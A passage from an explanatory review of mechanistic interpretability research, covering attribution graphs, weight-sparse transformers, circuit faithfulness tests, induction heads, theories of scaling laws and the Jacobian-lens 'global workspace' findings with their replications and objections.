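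The circuit suggested how to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating *Mary* as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as *Mary had a good day* raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a third *John* instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. The team acknowledges that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

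### Building an attribution graph

An attention head is a large unit that may do many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that uses features instead. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others on one prompt. It produced the antonym circuit for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers start by training a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the feed-forward layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If $a_{\ell'}$ are the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of layer $\ell$'s output is

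$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a_{\ell'},$$

where the $W$'s are learned weights. This makes graphs shorter. Where many layers in turn strengthen the same concept, one cross-layer feature can replace a long chain of nearly identical ones.

Replacing all the feed-forward layers with these imitations gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy prompts by selecting ones where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

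A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. So for each prompt, the researchers add back the difference between the real and imitated activations as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

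Freezing attention also simplifies the mathematics. With fixed attention weights, a head only computes a weighted sum, and so does every other step between one feature and the next. (The researchers freeze the rescaling step too.) The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them. The input to $t$ is the sum of these effects. If "Texas" has strength 2 and weight 1.5, "capital" has strength 1 and weight 2, and an error node contributes 0.5, the target feature's input is $3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5$.

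A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Researchers then manually group features that play the same role on that prompt. For instance, three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts can form one group if all that matters is that the word starts with D.

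The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*, which it completes with *Austin*. The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

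In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then activate features that promote *Austin*. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step recall with a more direct association.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and Austin features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

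To test the intermediate step, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered *Sacramento*. If the Texas features had played no part in the original answer, replacing them should not have produced the capital of California.

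*ADAG* (2026), a system for automating this kind of analysis, uses the example as a test case and reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced circuits through the model's own neurons without training a replacement model, so the two steps are less likely to be a product of the transcoder.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Attribution graphs failed to give satisfying insight on about three quarters of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried. One common reason is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why the model attended where it did. Given *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*, the model predicts *Sally*. The graph traces this prediction to the earlier *Sally*, but it can't show that the model attended there because the word before it was also *Aunt*. In a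 multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on option B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath and colleagues later attributed attention to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. OpenAI researchers who reviewed the work consider it progress, but say the method usually doesn't produce simple attention circuits because the computation is spread across many heads.

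Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a message with scrambled capitalization and spelling, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this.

Even where the features reconstruct the activations well, the replacement model may compute them differently than the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and to the version with error nodes. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences then grew substantially from layer to layer.

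*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one way this happens, using a small logic network with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections and still matched the network's behaviour. The Texas step is more believable because the method found it despite this tendency to remove intermediate steps, but the direct path from Dallas to Austin could be partly an artefact.

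The work published in 2026 reduces some of the labour and computation. Tracing neurons removes the need to train a transcoder, and *ADAG* automatically groups the units and describes what activates each group and what the group contributes to the output. Neither change by itself explains why an attention head attends where it does.

### Models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained new models whose circuits would be easier to find. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

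Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few of the residual stream's channels (the individual numbers that make it up). Spreading a concept over many channels, or a computation over many neurons, would use up connections needed elsewhere in the model. This encourages the model to use only a few channels or neurons for each job.

The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average value over the training data. At the same task performance, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models of similar overall ability.

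One circuit lets a model close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark. The circuit needs only two neurons, one channel for queries and keys, and one for values, joined by nine connections.

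*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares sparse-model circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels to GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each. Wang and colleagues did not explain the feed-forward layers in GPT-2. The comparison favours the sparse models because they were built to be interpretable and GPT-2 was not.

A second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model makes this mistake on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability.

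The drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as a dense model of the same ability. Increasing the sparsity of a model of fixed size makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

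Researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, training the two with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. These experiments show that some of the sparse model's signals correspond to ones the dense model uses, but not that the dense model has the same simple circuit.

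### Can a circuit do the task without being the model's own?

Two basic tests of a circuit are sufficiency and necessity. A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task after researchers ablate everything else, and necessary if the model fails after they ablate the circuit. Gao and colleagues' circuits passed both tests.

Drori (2026) found in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that a circuit can be sufficient for a task the model never learned. He trained small sparse models on simple stories and applied a similar pruning algorithm. In one task, about ten units were enough to continue prompts such as *when leo ran to the beach,* with the correct choice of *he* or *she*. He then changed the correct answers to *is* for male names and *when* for female names, which makes no sense in English. Pruning still produced a circuit, of about 30 units, that gave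 the correct answer more than 95% of the time.

Other circuits did a real task using a different method from the full model's. In one case, the original attention head attended back to the name, while the pruned head attended equally to every token. The pruned head still worked because the only value channels it kept were almost inactive except on names. In another case, a unit detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

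A pruned circuit can do well on the prompts used for pruning but fail on new ones. In prompts such as *when leo went to the shop, mia urged*, the correct next word is the pronoun for the first person named, here *him*. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person. The full model was right on 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits were wrong on nearly all of them.

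Drori ablated units by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits. His results are evidence against the pruning algorithm but provide little evidence about sparse training. A commenter on the post suggests that pruning can wrongly remove important parts when their effects cancel, and recommends adversarial ablations like those in parameter decomposition.

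### Self-repair

The necessity test can also make a part look less important than it is. Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads at once and expected the model to fail, since these heads write the answer. But the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, had begun to copy the name.

This is self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablation. A researcher who relied on the ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching revealed their role because it measured their direct effect on the output while the rest of the model ran normally. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

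Self-repair also means that a sufficient circuit can be incomplete. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either one is sufficient, and removing either one does no harm, but an explanation should include both. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a test of completeness. For a circuit $C$, a full model $M$ and any set $K$ of the circuit's parts, the gap

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

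should be small, where $F$ is the logit difference and $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ removed". If the researchers know only one of the two identical circuits and remove it, nothing is left of their explanation but the model still works, so the gap is large.

The indirect-object circuit matched the model well when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit describes the model's normal behaviour fairly well, but it is missing parts that matter once some heads are removed.

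### Swapping intermediate values

Ablation tests whether a component matters, but not whether it carries the information that the explanation assigns to it. An interchange intervention tests this by replacing an intermediate value with the one from another input. Suppose researchers think that a model answers questions about capitals in two steps:

$$S = \text{state}(\text{city}), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{capital}(S),$$

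and that a particular set of activations carries $S$. They run a base prompt, replace those activations with the ones from a source prompt, and compare the answer with what the two-step procedure predicts.

| Base prompt | Source of the activations | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Oakland | Sacramento |
| Dallas | Houston | Austin |
| Oakland | Dallas | Austin |

If the predictions hold for every pair of prompts, the two-step procedure is a causal abstraction of the model, which is a simpler description in which interventions have the same effects. In practice, researchers test many pairs and report how often the predictions are right. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment resembles the first row, but it is a weaker test because they chose which features to replace and adjusted how strongly to activate the new ones.

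Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies a similar idea to everything that doesn't matter according to the explanation. The researchers replace each activation with one from a random input that should be equivalent under the explanation. Activations that supposedly carry only the state can come from the Houston prompt, and activations that supposedly play no part can come from any prompt. If the explanation is right, performance should stay the same. A drop means the model was using information missing from the explanation.

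Causal scrubbing is harder to pass than ablation with averages, because its random replacements add misleading information as well as removing the correct information. Gao and colleagues write that they would need some version of it to be fully confident in their circuits. Drori thinks it may be too strict. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, every method currently scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones. One commenter on that post had been more hopeful about robust explanations until self-repair and negative heads made them hard to achieve in practice.

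Causal abstraction has a different weakness. Researchers have to supply the explanation and then find activations that match its variables. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues point to a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, who found that researchers can make any explanation fit any network if the match can be any nonlinear function. A successful interchange is therefore informative only if researchers restrict how variables can match activations, for example by requiring each variable to be a direction.

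### Compositional interpretation

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) aim to choose the parts more systematically before testing an explanation. They require an interpretation to be compositional, meaning that the explanations of the parts and of how they connect combine into an explanation of the whole. Each part must be explained both by its place in the model's structure and by what it computes, and the two explanations must agree. Without this requirement, a label based on a part's place might be wrong about its function, or a description based on behaviour might miss how the model produces that behaviour.

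Agreement is not enough, since one could truthfully describe every part as "a mathematical function". So the explanation must also contain enough detail to reconstruct what each part computes, within a chosen tolerance. Among the explanations that meet this condition, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They express the two aims as a total length in bits:

$$\underbrace{L(\text{explanation})}_{\text{complexity}} + \underbrace{L(\text{model's function} \mid \text{explanation})}_{\text{corrections still needed}}.$$

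The capitals example shows how length can favour one set of parts over another. Suppose a model can take any of 1,000 American cities and give the capital, governor and largest city of its state. A description that goes directly from city to answer needs 3,000 entries. A description that first looks up the state needs 1,150, of which 1,000 link cities to states and 150 hold the facts about the 50 states. If the model only ever gave the capital, the direct description would need 1,000 entries and the two-step one 1,050. The intermediate step makes the explanation shorter only when it has to cover several kinds of question.

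Gauderis and colleagues use the term compressive refinement for rewriting a model into simpler parts without changing its function. They prove that this shortens the whole explanation unless the parts become harder to interpret by more than the rewriting saves. How much harder the parts become to interpret is difficult to measure because it depends on the reader. They suggest favouring structures that people tend to find easy to interpret, such as sparse ones, but this assumes that the model's important behaviour can be understood. They use the framework to explain what methods such as transcoders and sparse training have in common, but leave turning it into a practical tool to future work.

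### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph applies to a single prompt because its attention weights, error nodes and active features all come from one run of the model. Changing Dallas to Houston in the prompt could change any of them. The graph also leaves out inactive features, although the model may give an answer because something suppressed a feature that would have prevented that answer.

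To explain behaviour across a class of prompts, researchers need connections that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Transcoders provide these, but many of these connections are meaningless because so many features share the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues removed many of the meaningless ones by giving more weight to connections between features that often occur together, but this also tends to hide cases where one feature prevents another from becoming active.

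They had more success with a narrow class of problems, the 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they kept only the features that were active on at least ten of these problems, most of the connections between features made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed into features for sums ending in 5. They could also check what each feature does on every problem, which is impossible for most uses of language.

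Researchers also need groups of features that keep the same role across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with *during*, and no single feature was active on all of them. An explanation of when the model says *during* would therefore have to combine many narrower features. Groups that researchers make by hand for one prompt may not fit the next. *ADAG* makes grouping across prompts more practical by forming 64 groups from a whole dataset of questions about capitals.

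Sparse models avoid some of these difficulties because each circuit covers a whole task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this approach to single weights, which can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

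Finally, the tests have to cover the class too, including inputs that distinguish the proposed mechanism from others that would otherwise give the same answers. Drori's prompts with two people of the same gender did this for pronouns. Lindsey and colleagues partly did this for rhymes. In one poem, they found that the model activated features for the rhyming word *rabbit* before it began the line ending in that word. They then activated features for either *rabbit* or *green* at the same point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. This shows that such features can control the ending of many poems, but not that the model normally plans its rhymes this way, since they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

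## Is there organisation above the level of single features and circuits?

Explaining a model one circuit at a time would mean explaining an enormous number of circuits, and the explanations together might be no easier to understand than the model. Studying features solved a similar problem at a lower level. The number of possible activation patterns grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody could study them one by one, but people can study features separately. Olah points out that the problem returns if there are too many features. An unordered list of millions of features would give no understanding of the model as a whole. People can understand a large database, by contrast, because its entries follow a structure.

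### Families and branches

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 form a family whose members differ in angle, and vision networks have other families whose members differ in size or hue. The connections between families follow the same pattern. Someone who knows how one curve detector connects to the next layer can largely work out how the others connect by rotating its connections, so one description with angle as a variable replaces many separate ones.

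Related features can also gather in the same place. Some vision networks split their layers into parallel branches that exchange no information until they rejoin. Researchers found that similar neurons, often a whole family, end up in the same branch, and called this branch specialisation. In a small experiment, they found the same grouping in the connections of a network without branches. The pattern breaks down in later layers. Olah suspects superposition is the cause, because features that share neurons interfere least when they are unrelated, so related features would be scattered. Cammarata later argued that ordinary architectural problems made InceptionV1's late layers look incoherent, which could also explain the breakdown.

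There are fewer examples from language models. Olah mentions neurons for "token X in language Y", which form a family that varies by token and language. The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is organised in a somewhat similar way, since researchers could replace the word, the operation and the language separately. These are isolated cases and don't show how a whole model is organised.

### Induction heads

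The clearest link between a small mechanism and a model's overall performance is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose the text so far is *The cat sat on the mat. The cat*. Two heads in different layers together predict *sat*:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position some information about the token before it. The position of *sat* now carries the information "preceded by *cat*".
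2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second *cat* forms a query for positions preceded by *cat*. This matches the key at *sat*, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies *sat* to the output and raises its score.

Induction heads generally predict [B] after a sequence [A][B] … [A]. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even on a random string that wasn't in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that they can work out-of-distribution in this sense, if the patterns early in the text are typical of what comes later.

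A single mechanism can affect the average loss. Suppose copying raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 80% on one token in twenty. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.22, which lowers the average over all tokens by about 0.10. Olah describes how induction heads cause a visible bump in the training curves of language models. They probably also explain a bump in the original study of how loss falls with scale, at the point where two-layer models overtake one-layer models. This fits the mechanism, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

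*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* makes the broader claim that these heads play a major part in in-context learning in general, in large models as well as small ones. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without any change to its parameters, and repeating a sequence is the simplest case of it.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the claim by ablation. The models had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt alone. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the drop was not simply due to the number of heads removed. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads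 but stayed above chance. It must have had another way to do part of the task, perhaps through self-repair.

The task was artificial. In ordinary text, *The* or *New* can have many different successors within one document, so the simple rule of copying whatever followed last time would often be wrong. The same researchers argue that induction heads adapt their attention to more of the context. The term "induction head" is also loose. The 2022 paper acknowledges that it first used the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, for example, induction heads help identify the repeated name, and other heads do the copying.

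*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) has since helped explain when the heads appear. It studies a modified transformer on a minimal version of the task. It proves that training can move the model's parameters in only 19 dimensions, and finds in experiments that three of these account for the emergence of the induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. This prediction about training is derived from the structure of a circuit, although for a much simpler model than those in use.

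### Deriving scaling laws from skills

The loss of language models falls as a power law as the number of parameters or the amount of data increases. Olah speculates that this smooth curve is the sum of many small reductions in loss, each from a new circuit such as induction heads, and that larger models have room for more of these circuits.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out a precise version of this idea. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently needed ones first. They also suppose that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the share of predictions that need quantum number $k$ is

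$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

If every missing quantum does equal damage when a prediction needs it, a network that has learned the first $n$ quanta has an excess loss of

$$L - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss of a network with all of them. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, then $n$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters $N$, and the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

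The exponent for data is different. If a network learns a quantum only after a fixed number of training examples that use it, $D$ examples are enough to learn about $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ quanta. The excess loss then falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, halving the excess loss would take twice as many parameters or four times as much data. Real exponents are much smaller, so the same improvement takes far more parameters or data.

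The model also explains how new abilities can appear suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, but the overall loss averages over the effects of a huge number of quanta.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets made of separate tasks. For language models, they sorted a model's predictions into skills using gradients, which indicate how training would change the parameters to improve a prediction. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law with the exponent that the measured scaling law requires. They call this result tentative.

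Later work supports some of the assumptions better than others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in frequencies from a theory of the data instead of assuming it, but the theory suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel rather than one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training time. A rival "Domino" model, in which a network starts each skill after finishing the previous one, makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published scaling laws. Neither model works if frequencies fall only as $1/k$, because both then predict that larger networks are no better than small ones.

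### Deriving scaling laws from superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, explain the same curves by how features overlap. Under weak superposition, a network represents only the most frequent features, and does so without interference. The loss depends on how common the features left out are, much as it depends on missing skills in the quantization model. Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, but their directions overlap.

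The effect of size under strong superposition follows from geometry. Take a direction of length 1 in a space with $d$ dimensions. Its squared overlaps with the $d$ axes add up to 1, so they average $1/d$. The same average holds for two directions $u$ and $v$ chosen at random:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot v)^2\big] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L \propto \frac{1}{d}$$

if the part of the loss that depends on size comes from this interference. Doubling the dimension from 1,000 to 2,000 halves the average squared overlap from 0.001 to 0.0005. Unlike the quantization model, this predicts nearly the same exponent for a wide range of feature frequencies.

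Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, and the models' losses matched the predictions quantitatively. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind fitted to its own models in 2022, was also consistent with them. The relevant dimension is the width of the residual stream, so these results are compatible with the recent evidence that most neurons have one main function.

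The two theories disagree about what a larger model gains. In the quantization model, a larger network learns skills that a smaller one lacks, while under strong superposition it represents the same features with less interference. A good fit to the loss curve can't show which theory is right, just as correct answers couldn't show whether a network used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Measurements inside the model are more informative, and so far they support strong superposition more directly than discrete skills. But both theories derive the average loss from statistics about skills or features without describing any particular one, so neither could predict whether a given model knows the capital of Texas.

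### The Jacobian lens

Another kind of organisation would be a common format that many circuits read from and write to. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported one in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They first looked for representations of things that a model could put into words, even if it isn't about to say them.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures what an activation generally disposes the model to say. The researchers consider a small change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and calculate how it would change the final layer at the same position and every later one. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over positions $t$ and $t'$ and over 1,000 prompts:

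$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{t \le t'} \; \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}.$$

Here $h_L(t')$ is the residual stream after the last layer at position $t'$.

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last steps, which turn the result into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

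where $W_U$ is the model's output matrix. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the use it is making of the concept in that prompt.

The older logit lens omits $J_\ell$ and treats the activation as if it came from the last layer. This works fairly well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones. The tuned lens uses a matrix trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

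Each token has a direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector, which researchers can add, remove or swap. The J-space is the set of activations that a few of these vectors, typically no more than 25, can combine to form. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026. The original lens averages derivatives across positions, some of which contribute very noisy ones. The new lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. It also changes how derivatives pass through some of the model's nonlinear steps and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, the new lens identified the intermediate steps of a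 model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

### What the workspace claim says

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the human brain work in parallel, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. People can report this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has a similar function in language models. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

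To test the model's reports of its own thoughts, researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens just before the answer. When they swapped the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered *Rugby*.

To test control over the contents, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence as usual, but "orange" ranked first in the lens output in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it, and most often when the model was told to think about it.

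The test of reasoning used prompts such as *The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is*. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, replacing the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8". But swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it works out the answer.

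The researchers also obtained representations of the same concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. They split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance in the report experiment and 10–15% in the reasoning experiment, yet it had most of the effect:

| What the researchers exchanged | Report: new item among the five likeliest words | Reasoning: new answer likeliest |
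|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A workspace should also make the same representation available for different purposes. The researchers exchanged one country's vector for another's in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The model gave the answer for the new item in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. Most failures involved concepts, especially numbers, that were only weakly present in the lens before the exchange.

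Other uses of the same information don't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was answering questions about a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The weights provide structural evidence for a shared format. In the middle layers, the feed-forward parts amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads seem to specialise in passing J-space content between positions. Ablating the top 1% of these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an inserted concept from 54% to 9%. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% after ablating random heads.

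### Replications and objections

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, and one of them, Neel Nanda, replicated some of the findings on an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda concludes that the J-space clearly captures something significant inside models, whether or not it resembles a global workspace. He agrees that the hypothesis led to useful predictions but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis done after the results are known.

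Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated the experiments on an ordinary transformer and on two that run the same layers several times. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on circulating signals, which looped models resemble more closely than an ordinary transformer, where information passes through the layers once. Both looped models had a workspace, but it worked differently in each. Ouro rebuilds the contents in every loop, so an intervention has to continue through all the remaining loops. In Huginn, an intervention works only within about two loops. Huginn put concepts it had computed itself into words in 98% of trials, but never did so in 97 trials with concepts that the researchers had inserted. The properties that define a workspace therefore don't always occur together.

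The evidence is weaker for Mamba models, which carry information from token to token in a recurrent state instead of using attention. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, could read intermediate concepts from both the residual stream and this state. But replacing one concept with another redirected the models' answers only to a limited and variable degree. With a stronger steering method, the models often named the inserted concept instead of using it to answer the question. For example, if researchers replace the concept of Brazil with Mexico in a question about a country's language, a model that uses the new concept should answer *Spanish*, not *Mexico*.

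A correct answer may not show where a model's reasoning takes place. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built small models in which one module has information about who holds each object and another about where each person is. To answer where the football is, the first module could send the holder's name for the second to look up, or it could somehow compute the location and send that. Accuracy and ablation don't distinguish these two cases.

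He and Wu's test takes the message from another input and chooses the facts so that each possibility gives a different answer:

| | Holder of the football | Holder's location |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | Jeff | Room |
| Input that supplies the message | Bill | Kitchen |

In the original input, Bill is in the hospital. After the transplant, a model that ignores the message outputs *room*, one that only passes on a finished answer outputs *kitchen*, and one that combines the message with its own knowledge outputs *hospital*. In the main models, 97% of the answers were of the last kind. Of two other models that differed only in their training data, one passed on answers and the other combined information, although they looked alike on accuracy, ablation and ordinary patching.

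Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with countries partly addresses this concern. The same swap produced a new capital, language or continent depending on the question, so the vector can't contain just one finished answer. However, the swap succeeded in only 40% of trials at normal strength, and the test doesn't identify which parts of the model do the combining.

It is also unclear whether the J-space is a single thing. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, welcome the results as a landmark. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but find the evidence that these form a single stream inconclusive. Representations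 for arithmetic and for creative writing, for example, might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other. The lens could still group them together, because it selects directions by their influence on later words. The vectors' wide influence is therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose them.

Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how information enters the J-space. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it can't show how concepts relate to each other. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, either because the workspace begins later or because the lens fails there.

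The J-space also accounts for only part of a model's competence, so fully understanding this workspace would still leave much of what a language model does unexplained. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model still classified sentiment, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed much less than those on the two-step questions.

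## Can traits of the whole model be read from its activations directly?

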